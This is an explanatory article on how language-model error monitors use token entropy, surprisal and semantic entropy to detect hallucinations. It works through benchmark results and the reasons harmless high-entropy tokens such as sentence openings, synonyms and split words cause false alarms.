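# Separating harmless high-entropy tokens from real uncertainty in language-model error monitors

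## What does an error monitor read from a model's token probabilities?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An error monitor is a separate system that scores the model's output for likely mistakes, then flags, blocks or escalates whatever scores above a threshold. Many monitors build their score from the token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to collect. They rely on a model's tendency to spread its probability over several candidates when it lacks a fact and to put nearly all of it on one when it has the fact.

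A model can also spread probability across several tokens when nothing is wrong, because a sentence can open in several good ways and one synonym can replace another. A monitor that treats all such spread as a sign of possible error will flag some correct text merely because it could have been worded differently. Researchers have tried to filter out the harmless spread by grouping words or answers that share a meaning, giving some tokens less weight, and comparing models of different sizes.

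### Token entropy and surprisal

The probabilities that a model gives to all possible next tokens at one position form the next-token distribution. Write $p(v)$ for the probability of token $v$, given the prompt and the text so far. Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every candidate is equally likely.

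Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, work a small case. A model must fill the gap in "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", and it gives "raise" 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. Then

$$H = 0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

Had the model put 0.9 on one verb and split the rest evenly, the entropy would have been about 0.4.

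The figures 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 in that sum are surprisals. Surprisal is $-\log p$ of the token the model actually wrote, and entropy is the average surprisal expected before the model picks a token. If the model writes "hold", the surprisal is 2.30, but the entropy at that position is 0.90 whichever verb it writes. For comparison, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) puts natural language at roughly 2.5 nats per token, which is the entropy of a choice among about twelve equally likely tokens.

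Neither surprisal nor entropy is a probability of error. Low surprisal means only that the model gave the text a high probability. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), both measures must be calibrated against known right and wrong answers before they can be treated as probabilities of being correct. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film, and it consistently answered "The Gangster" instead of "The Kentuckian". A monitor that looks for probability spread over several options would find little sign of such a consistent error.

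Monitors often work from incomplete probabilities because commercial interfaces that expose them usually return only those of the few most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that entropy computed from such a list is probably a slight underestimate. The missing probabilities seem to matter little for detecting errors. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) built a monitor on the top 20 tokens at each position. When they recomputed one model's entropies from the full vocabulary, the main summary scores separated right from wrong answers almost exactly as well as before.

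### From token scores to a flag

One wrong fact usually covers several tokens. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, a benchmark of 20,751 claims with true-or-false labels, give the example of a wrong dollar amount that the model wrote as "$", "1", "," and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could just as well stand in a correct answer, so it would be arbitrary to call them wrong or right by themselves. A monitor therefore combines the scores of all the tokens in a claim, or in a whole answer, into one number. For token scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the usual rules are

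$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_i s_i, \qquad \text{sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

When the scores are surprisals, their sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire text. Dividing that sum by $n$ gives the mean, also called the length-normalised score. Perplexity is the exponential of this mean.

The sum, mean and maximum of token entropies can each mislead a monitor. Suppose a 50-token answer has 49 tokens with an entropy of 0.1 nats and one, inside a wrong date, with 2.3. Its entropies sum to 7.2, while those of a correct 100-token answer at 0.1 nats per token sum to 10, so the sum ranks the correct answer as more suspicious. The mean ranks this pair correctly, but narrowly, at 0.144 against 0.100. If a correct 50-token answer has five harmless words at 1.0 nat each and the rest at 0.1, its mean is 0.19, higher than that of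 the answer with the wrong date. The maximum would still flag the date, but it would be just as high for an answer with a single harmless word at 2.3 nats.

Whichever rule produces the score, the monitor then compares it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong claims score 1.4 and 0.6, and three correct ones score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of a wrong and a correct claim, and the wrong claim scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

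How much the rule matters is clear from the tests that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. These are the AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones by entropy alone:

| Model | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Summed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.556 | 0.840 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.774 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.728 | 0.795 | 0.818 |
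| Qwen-3 8B | 0.570 | 0.539 | 0.601 |

The sum scores highest in every row, but much of its signal must come from response length rather than entropy. For GPT-OSS 20B on the same problems, mean surprisal has an AUROC of 0.413, worse than guessing, while summed surprisal, which is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, has 0.907. Models plausibly write more on problems that they go on to fail. The sum loses its advantage on open-ended chat, where Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared entropy with a judge model's marks for 11 categories of conversation. For Phi-3.5-Mini, mean entropy correlated with the marks at 0.91 and summed entropy at 0.14. The researchers conclude that no single summary is reliably best.

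Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, argue that averaging over all tokens dilutes a short factual error, while the single least likely token may belong to a rare but correct name or an oddly split word. They instead average the token probabilities over each pair of neighbouring words and use the lowest pair average. For Llama-2-7B on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, perplexity, which averages over all tokens, had an AUROC below 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for the least likely token and about 0.84 for the lowest pair average. On Natural Questions, another question set, the three methods scored within three points of one another.

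A method with a respectable AUROC can still be a poor monitor. On the *MUCH* claims, token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.737, and the best of the five methods that Dentan and colleagues compared reached 0.772. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of correct claims, that best method caught 48% of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 1,000 claims were wrong, it would catch 48 errors and raise 90 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags would be mistaken. A fixed threshold can also become unreliable. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that changing the prompt instructions or answer formatting can shift the entropies without changing the model's capabilities.

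### Two kinds of uncertainty, one number

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for an ideal model, because several continuations are possible. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two sentence openings about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in ..." the next token is largely fixed, so a model that spreads its probability over many tokens there is missing a fact. After "Vänern is ..." many continuations are natural, and more training would not change that.

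In an invented example, a weak model continues the first prompt with "Sweden" at 0.6, "Finland" at 0.3 and "Norway" at 0.1. A strong model continues the second with "a" at 0.6, "the" at 0.3 and "located" at 0.1. Both entropies are 0.90 nats, the same as for the Bank of Canada's three verbs. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so no threshold on token entropy can tell these cases apart. Any method that does so must use outside information, such as what the words mean or what a larger model would predict. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions in their experiments.

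Even this textbook pair is imperfect, because Vänern is also the largest lake in the European Union. Some probability on "the" after the first prompt would therefore not indicate ignorance.

Some researchers doubt that the two categories suit language. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model may spread its probability over a dozen right answers. These answers differ in meaning, so the researchers would not call the spread noise. Ambiguous questions don't fit the categories well either, because the user can remove the uncertainty by clarifying. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions with exactly one right answer and 539 matched questions that accept any one of several. They scored each method by how well it picks out the answers to reject, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for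 a perfect ranking. Averaged over five models, mean token entropy scored 0.593 on the first set and only 0.405 on the second.

Token probabilities also reflect surface-form uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how to word a settled meaning. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" receive different token-level scores even though they state the same fact, and that a model entirely certain of the fact can look highly uncertain because it has many ways to phrase it.

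A benign high-entropy token is a token at a high-entropy position whose likely alternatives would not make the text less correct. The alternatives may be other wordings of the same fact, such as synonyms or different sentence openings, or other true answers, such as a different desert animal. Because the definition depends on correctness, such a token cannot be recognised from its entropy.

### Splitting entropy into between and within

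Most remedies rest on one piece of algebra. Sort the candidate tokens into groups. Let $P_k$ be the total probability of group $k$, and let $H_k$ be the entropy inside that group once its probabilities have been rescaled to add up to 1. Then

$$H = \underbrace{-\sum_{k} P_k \log P_k}_{\text{between groups}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k} P_k H_k}_{\text{average within groups}}$$

This is the chain rule for entropy. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) also gives the names recursivity and grouping rule for an equivalent special case. The rule holds because picking a token amounts to picking a group and then a token within it, so the token's probability is the group's probability times the token's probability within the group. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging over all tokens gives the two terms.

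Suppose a model is completing "The thieves stole the ..." and gives "painting" 0.4, "art" 0.4 and "sculpture" 0.2. The total entropy is 1.055 nats. If "painting" and "art" are treated as two ways of saying the same thing, the two groups have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy between them is 0.500 nats. The words in the first group are equally likely, so the entropy within it is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats, which contributes 0.555 when weighted by the group's probability of 0.8. The second group has one member and adds nothing. The parts sum to the total, 0.500 + 0.555 = 1.055. A monitor that scores only the between-group part therefore leaves out slightly more than half of the entropy, treating it as a difference in wording.

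The same algebra applies to whole answers. To estimate semantic entropy, a monitor samples several answers to a question, groups those that share a meaning and keeps only the entropy between groups.

The within-group term is never negative, so for a given distribution, grouping can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. Good groups raise the AUROC by lowering the scores of correct text more than those of errors. If the groups are bad, the score loses the spread that would have revealed an error.

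People disagree about how to choose the groups, though not about the identity. The stolen artwork example shows why. "Art" is a looser word for both a painting and a sculpture, so it could be grouped with either. Grouping it with "sculpture" gives an entropy of 0.673 nats between groups and 0.382 within them. If the monitor flags between-group entropy above 0.6, it flags the word under this grouping but passes it under the earlier grouping with "painting", although the model and its probabilities are identical. Grouping by meaning doesn't prevent the false alarm in the desert animals example, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things and both are right. Putting all acceptable answers in one group would prevent it, but the monitor would already need to know which answers are acceptable.

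## Which tokens raise the score when nothing is wrong?

The table shows six harmless reasons why a model's next-token probability spreads across several options. The examples come from an invented answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and every option is acceptable.

| Source | Text so far | Likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of an answer | Nothing yet; the user asked when the bridge opened | "The", "It", "Sydney" |
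| Start of a sentence or line | "The bridge opened in 1932." | "It", "Construction", "Today" |
| Synonyms and paraphrases | "Construction" | "began", "started" |
| Choice of the next fact | "The bridge carries" | "cars", "trains", "pedestrians" |
| Formatting | "It opened on" | "19" (for "19 March"), "March" (for "March 19") |
| Words split into several tokens | "It attracts photo" | "graphers", "journalists" |

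These sources of entropy often occur at the same token. After a full stop, for example, the next-token distribution covers both which fact to state next and how to begin stating it.

### At a punctuation mark and just after it

A model's entropy is usually much higher when it chooses the word after a full stop than when it chooses the full stop itself. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured how entropy changed over the course of sentences written by two news summarisers, PEGASUS and BART. For both models, entropy was highest in the first tenth of a sentence and lowest in the last tenth. On CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries mostly copy from the article, entropy fell below 2 nats after a fifth of the sentence. On XSum, where summaries rephrase the article in one sentence, it began to drop considerably only after four-fifths.

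Xu and colleagues explain the CNN/Daily Mail results by proposing that the model first selects which sentence of the article to use, with high entropy, and then copies it with low entropy. Much of the entropy at the start of a sentence would then come from choosing which fact to state. The same is probably true after a line break, although they measured only sentences.

Punctuation marks themselves tend to have low entropy. In one example, the commas around "who has not been identified" had entropies of 0.4 and 0.1 nats, while the clause between them had 2.2. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) examined an older summariser that can either copy a word or generate one. On CNN/Daily Mail, the tokens it generated with high certainty were often punctuation marks, especially full stops. These are all news summarisers from 2020 and 2021, so the exact entropy levels may differ in current assistants.

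Entropy also rises inside sentences, where a new phrase begins. Xu and colleagues found that a token in the same phrase as the one before it, such as "York" after "New", usually had low entropy, and that entropy increased with the number of phrase boundaries between two words. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that high-entropy tokens in reasoning traces are often connectives such as "however" and "thus", though a different connective may lead to a different argument.

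*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a display that colours uncertain words for readers after a common cleaning step, removing punctuation and formatting symbols. This makes the display easier to read. Given these measurements, though, removing punctuation probably prevents few false alarms, because commas and full stops already have low scores and the word after each mark is not removed. Removing list markers and bold type may help more, since a model may be uncertain whether to use a bullet or a number.

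### Openings, and facts at high entropy

How widely a model spreads probability across possible openings to an answer depends on its training. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), base models, which have learned only to predict text, begin with diverse outputs, and the later training that makes them assistants sharply concentrates probability early in the answer. This finding comes from *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), which compared base and tuned Llama models on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to story writing. An assistant may therefore start an answer with little spread where its base model would have had a lot.

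In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) left out the first token when they compared correct text with errors, because its probabilities differed from those of later tokens whether or not it was wrong.

In a short factual answer, however, the first word may be the answer itself. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip whitespace, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", then measure the entropy of the first token that carries content. Across two question sets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers and counts how many agree in meaning with the original. Always ignoring the opening would keep a monitor from flagging the choice between "The" and "It" in longer answers, but it would lose a strong signal on short factual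 questions.

Factual tokens can have low or high entropy, so a monitor can't assume that high entropy reflects only style. In the summaries that Xu and colleagues studied, each word of "16 felony counts" had an entropy below 0.1 nats, probably because the model copied the phrase. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) examines watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens. One watermarking method leaves tokens with entropy below 0.695 unchanged to protect the quality of the text, but many factual tokens were above that threshold. Numbers, identifiers and dates in particular can have several forms that look plausible locally, although the context supports only one. When a model's probability is split between "19" and "March", it is choosing a date format, but a split between "19" and "20" may reflect uncertainty about the date itself.

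### Surface form competition

Synonyms divide the probability of one idea among several strings. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so probability assigned to one string is unavailable to the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name.

The researchers studied this in multiple-choice tests, where the model's answer is often taken to be the listed option with the highest probability. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may favour "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, which leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath".

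An error monitor can flag a right answer because the model has split its probability among several wordings. Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.8, "whirlpool bath" 0.1 and "puddle" 0.1, and either bath is a right answer. "Whirlpool bath" and "puddle" both have a surprisal of 2.30 nats, so a monitor that reads surprisal cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Adding the probabilities of the two baths gives 0.9, for a surprisal of only 0.11 nats.

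Holtzman and colleagues corrected for the effect without listing any synonyms. They divided the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:", here written $x_0$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}$$

A rare phrase has a small denominator, so the division makes up for its rarity. Compared with using raw probability, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another science test.

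A gain in accuracy does not prove that competition between synonyms had caused the errors. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore worked out how much harm it could do at most. Let $M$ be the total probability of the listed answers. All unlisted wordings together can hold no more than $1 - M$. If that remainder is smaller than the lead of the top answer over the runner-up, competition cannot have changed the model's choice:

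$$1 - M < P(\text{top}) - P(\text{second})$$

In the example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the combined probability of "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested six models on three question sets. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers. However, putting more probability on the listed answers did not reliably improve accuracy. For OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, showing the options raised that probability substantially but lowered accuracy.

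A fixed answer format can remove harmless entropy from a monitor's score without making the model any more likely to be right. Ordinary prose has no list of options, so the model still spreads probability across synonyms.

### Words in several pieces

When a model splits a word into several tokens, it spreads the uncertainty about that word over several positions. Suppose the text is "The bridge attracts" and the model gives 0.25 each to "tourists", "climbers", "photographers" and "photojournalists". The entropy over whole words is $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats. If the last two words share the first token "photo", that token has a probability of 0.5, and the entropy at the first position is only 1.04 nats. The remaining 0.35 nats is the entropy at the second position, 0.69 nats, times the 0.5 chance of reaching it.

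If the model writes "photographers", one harmless word choice raises the scores of two tokens, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 nats would flag both. A monitor that reads only first tokens understates the entropy of the word choice, measuring 1.04 nats instead of 1.39.

Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, estimated whole-word entropy with GPT-2 small by sampling 512 complete words at each position and averaging their surprisals. Over a collection of English stories, whole-word entropy was consistently higher than first-token entropy, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions. A monitor that uses only first-token entropy therefore understates uncertainty most for words that often carry factual content. The gap may be smaller in models with larger vocabularies,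 which split fewer words into multiple tokens.

### HalluEntity: how often the scores raise false alarms

To measure the combined effect, researchers need text in which each small unit is labeled right or wrong. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, built such a dataset, HalluEntity, from 157 biographies by ChatGPT. The biographies came from an earlier benchmark, where they had been split into single facts and each fact checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o mapped the verdicts back onto the original text, and the researchers verified and corrected the result by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is labeled correct and the place is labeled hallucinated, meaning false or unsupported.

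The dataset has 18,785 of these units. The researchers call them entities, although they include ordinary words such as "he" and "on". About 15% are hallucinated, and the share rises from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six.

Yeh and colleagues compared five scores, averaging the token scores within each entity. Besides surprisal and entropy, they tested three that use more information:

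- Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) asks an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, about the likely alternatives to each token.
- Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies a token's surprisal by how much the sentence's meaning changes without the token.
- Focus scores only keywords. It adds surprisal to an entropy term, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries over part of the score from earlier tokens on which the model draws.

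The results below use the probabilities of Llama 3 8B. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of errors that the monitor flags. Both are measured at the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds and would be about 0.15 for random scores.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
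|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

At its best threshold, entropy flags more than three-quarters of all entities, and its precision is barely higher than that of random flagging. CCP reaches its best F1 by flagging every entity, although its higher AUPRC suggests that its top-ranked flags are better than entropy's. Focus flags only about a quarter of the entities and still catches two-thirds of the errors, but more than 60% of its flags are wrong.

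The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Across 17 models, AUROC ranged from 0.543 to 0.656 for entropy and from 0.744 to 0.785 for Focus. Larger models in the same family were seldom noticeably better. All five scores performed poorly when errors were rare. In biographies with fewer than 10% hallucinated entities, the best F1 was only around 0.2.

The false alarms follow the pattern Xu and colleagues found in summaries. Surprisal raised the most false alarms in the first six words of a sentence, where errors are rarest, and missed the most errors in the last six, where errors are most common. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, surprisal was higher for the opening "Fernandinho began" than for "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005".

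SAR had the fewest false alarms for most types of word but also missed the most errors. For instance, it gives little weight to the second mention of "Santa Cruz", because deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the sentence's meaning. Focus ignores words such as "is" and "to" but tends to flag names whether or not they are correct. It flagged "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both of which were correct.

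Some of Focus's advantage probably comes from the labelling rule. Yeh and colleagues count neutral words such as "he", "in" and "on" as correct, and Focus gives a score of zero to everything outside its keywords. Focus can therefore gain AUROC just by separating nouns from prepositions. Its many false alarms on names suggest that it is much worse at separating true names from false ones.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the low figures for surprisal and entropy come from the probabilities that 17 other models assigned to its text. Those models' uncertainty may differ from ChatGPT's. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, also used an outside model. Entropy reached an AUROC of just 0.551 in that test, which Itkin attributed to the use of a small proxy model. HalluEntity is therefore stronger evidence about monitors that use a second model's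 probabilities than about monitors that use those of the model that wrote the text.

### The first token of an error

Snel and Oh reproduced the probabilities that three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B assigned to their own outputs in RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries. Annotators had marked every span that contradicts the source document or lacks support in it. The typical hallucinated span was six to eight tokens long.

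Entropy separated hallucinated from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. This is probably because each token depends on those before it. A model may be unsure which city to name, but once it has written the first piece of the wrong name, it has little uncertainty about the remaining pieces.

A monitor should therefore treat a high score as the possible start of an error and check the whole phrase, without averaging over it, which would dilute the score. Itkin found that errors in RAGTruth cluster strongly. The next word is hallucinated 90.2% of the time after a hallucinated word, but only 0.6% of the time after a correct one. A detector that processed the whole sequence reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for one that scored each word separately. Both used the same 33 measurements, which included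 overlap with the source and entailment as well as token probabilities.

The AUROC of 0.8 may overstate how well entropy works as an alarm. Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with correct tokens in general, many of which fall inside phrases and are easy to predict. Errors often start at the beginning of a phrase, where harmless entropy is also high, so telling wrong phrase openings from correct ones is probably harder than the comparison they tested. Snel and Oh also found that how easily first hallucinated tokens could be detected varied greatly between responses.

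### What false alarms cost

Correct tokens usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a 500-token answer contains 5 wrong tokens, and a monitor flags 80% of wrong tokens and 5% of correct ones. It flags 4 of the 5 wrong tokens and about 25 of the 495 correct ones, so only 4 of about 29 flags are right, a precision of about 14%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of wrong tokens, $r$ the share of them that the monitor flags and $f$ the share of correct tokens that it flags, then

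$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Precision depends heavily on $\pi$. By Itkin's count, 5.6% of words in RAGTruth are hallucinated. At that rate, a 500-token answer would contain 28 wrong tokens, and the same monitor would have a precision of about 49%. With only 5 wrong tokens, it would reach 50% only if it flagged at most 0.8% of correct tokens.

The assumption that the monitor catches 80% of wrong tokens is also generous if the 5 wrong tokens form a single span. A monitor that catches only the first would have one correct flag among about 26. That flag might lead a reviewer to the whole error, but the reviewer would still have to check 25 harmless places to find it.

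Style alone can easily account for every false alarm allowed at a 5% rate. In a 500-token answer with sentences averaging 20 tokens, a monitor that flagged only the first word of each sentence would raise about 25 alarms, or 5% of the tokens.

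## How does semantic entropy measure doubt about meaning?

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined it.

Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one run and G12D on the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will get a low semantic entropy score.

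### From samples to a score

The algorithm has three steps:

1. The model answers the question $M$ times, usually ten. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, must be high enough for the answers to vary.
2. An entailment model compares the answers, and the monitor puts those that share a meaning into one semantic cluster.
3. The monitor adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and computes the entropy over the clusters.

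In the second step, two answers share a meaning if each follows from the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse doesn't hold because she could have been born in another French city, so the two answers differ in meaning. The entailment model processes each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the monitor rarely has to compare them all. If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C, so the monitor only has to check each new answer against one member of each existing cluster. When all ten answers agree, nine comparisons are enough. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two question sets and found that their entailment model correctly classified whether answers meant the same thing in 93% and 95% of cases.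 Its mistakes can raise or lower the score.

For a question $x$, the probability of a cluster $c$ and the semantic entropy are

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x),$$

where $s$ runs over the answers in the cluster. This is the between-group term of the chain rule, applied to whole answers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two leaves clusters of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

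Now suppose that a monitor samples ten answers to a question about a city, no two of them worded alike, and gives each a weight of one tenth. Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate outcome, is $\log 10 = 2.303$ nats whatever the answers mean:

| Ten differently worded answers | Naive entropy (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All name Paris | 2.303 | 0 |
| Eight name Paris, two name Lyon | 2.303 | 0.500 |
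| Each names a different city | 2.303 | 2.303 |

In the middle row, the clusters have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is $0.8 \times 0.223 + 0.2 \times 1.609 = 0.500$. The other 1.80 nats come from the eight ways of saying Paris and the two ways of saying Lyon.

A model can score zero and still be uncertain. If it answers Paris 80% of the time and Lyon 20%, the chance that every sampled answer is Paris is 11% with ten samples and 33% with five. The number of samples also limits the maximum score. With ten samples, it cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.303 nats, however many cities the model might name.

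### Probabilities or counts

The table gives every answer the same weight. The standard version of semantic entropy uses the model's token probabilities instead, which creates a problem with length. An answer's probability shrinks with every added token, so a full sentence can look far less likely than a single word with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore weight each answer of $N$ tokens by its length-normalised probability:

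$$w(s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalisation has some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

Consider three sampled answers. "Paris" is one token with a log-probability of −0.2, "The capital of France is Paris" is six tokens with a total of −3.0, and "Lyon" is one token at −2.0. Without normalisation, the sentence has a probability of 0.05 and counts for less than "Lyon" at 0.14. With it, the sentence has a weight of 0.61. The two Paris answers then add up to 1.43, which cannot be a probability, so the monitor divides each cluster's weight by the total for all clusters:

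$$\hat P(C_k) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} w(s)}{\sum_{j} \sum_{s \in C_j} w(s)}$$

The clusters come out at 0.91 for Paris and 0.09 for Lyon, with an entropy of 0.29 nats.

Many commercial services return only text. For these, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which replaces the cluster probability with the share of samples in the cluster:

$$\hat P(C_k) = \frac{n_k}{M}$$

The three answers now give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and an entropy of 0.64 nats. The results can differ this much on a few samples, but Farquhar and colleagues found that both versions detect errors about equally well.

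The 2023 version instead took the unweighted average of $-\log P(C_k)$ over the clusters found, which gives a rare cluster as much influence as a common one. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 1.20 nats, although the entropy is 0.33. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that weighting clusters by their probability gave much better results. The group also found software bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

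### The 2023 and 2024 experiments

Even with these flaws, semantic entropy did modestly better than naive entropy in the first experiment. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters on TriviaQA, where a model answers trivia questions from memory, and CoQA, where it answers questions about a supplied passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.802 for length-normalised naive entropy. On CoQA the figures were 0.767 and 0.753.

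The number of clusters helps explain the result. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 3.89 clusters when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

Semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5, which gave varied but still sensible answers. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the accuracy of the meaning comparison fell to 61%.

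The 2024 experiment, published in *Nature*, was larger. Farquhar and colleagues used six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 400 test questions from each of five sets:

- TriviaQA;
- SQuAD, general knowledge drawn from Wikipedia;
- NQ-Open, real Google queries;
- BioASQ, life sciences;
- SVAMP, elementary arithmetic word problems.

Each model answered in one sentence, without a supporting passage. GPT-4 graded one low-temperature answer against the reference answer, and the researchers computed the entropies from ten more answers sampled at temperature 1. They used GPT-3.5 as the entailment model.

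Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy. Two methods that learn from labelled examples scored about the same as naive entropy. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether one of them is true, reached 0.698. Embedding regression, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict correctness, reached 0.687.

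In one example, Llama 2 70B was asked which sector of construction covers refineries and mills, and it kept answering "industrial" in differently structured sentences. Naive entropy wrongly marked this as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not, because the answers all had the same meaning.

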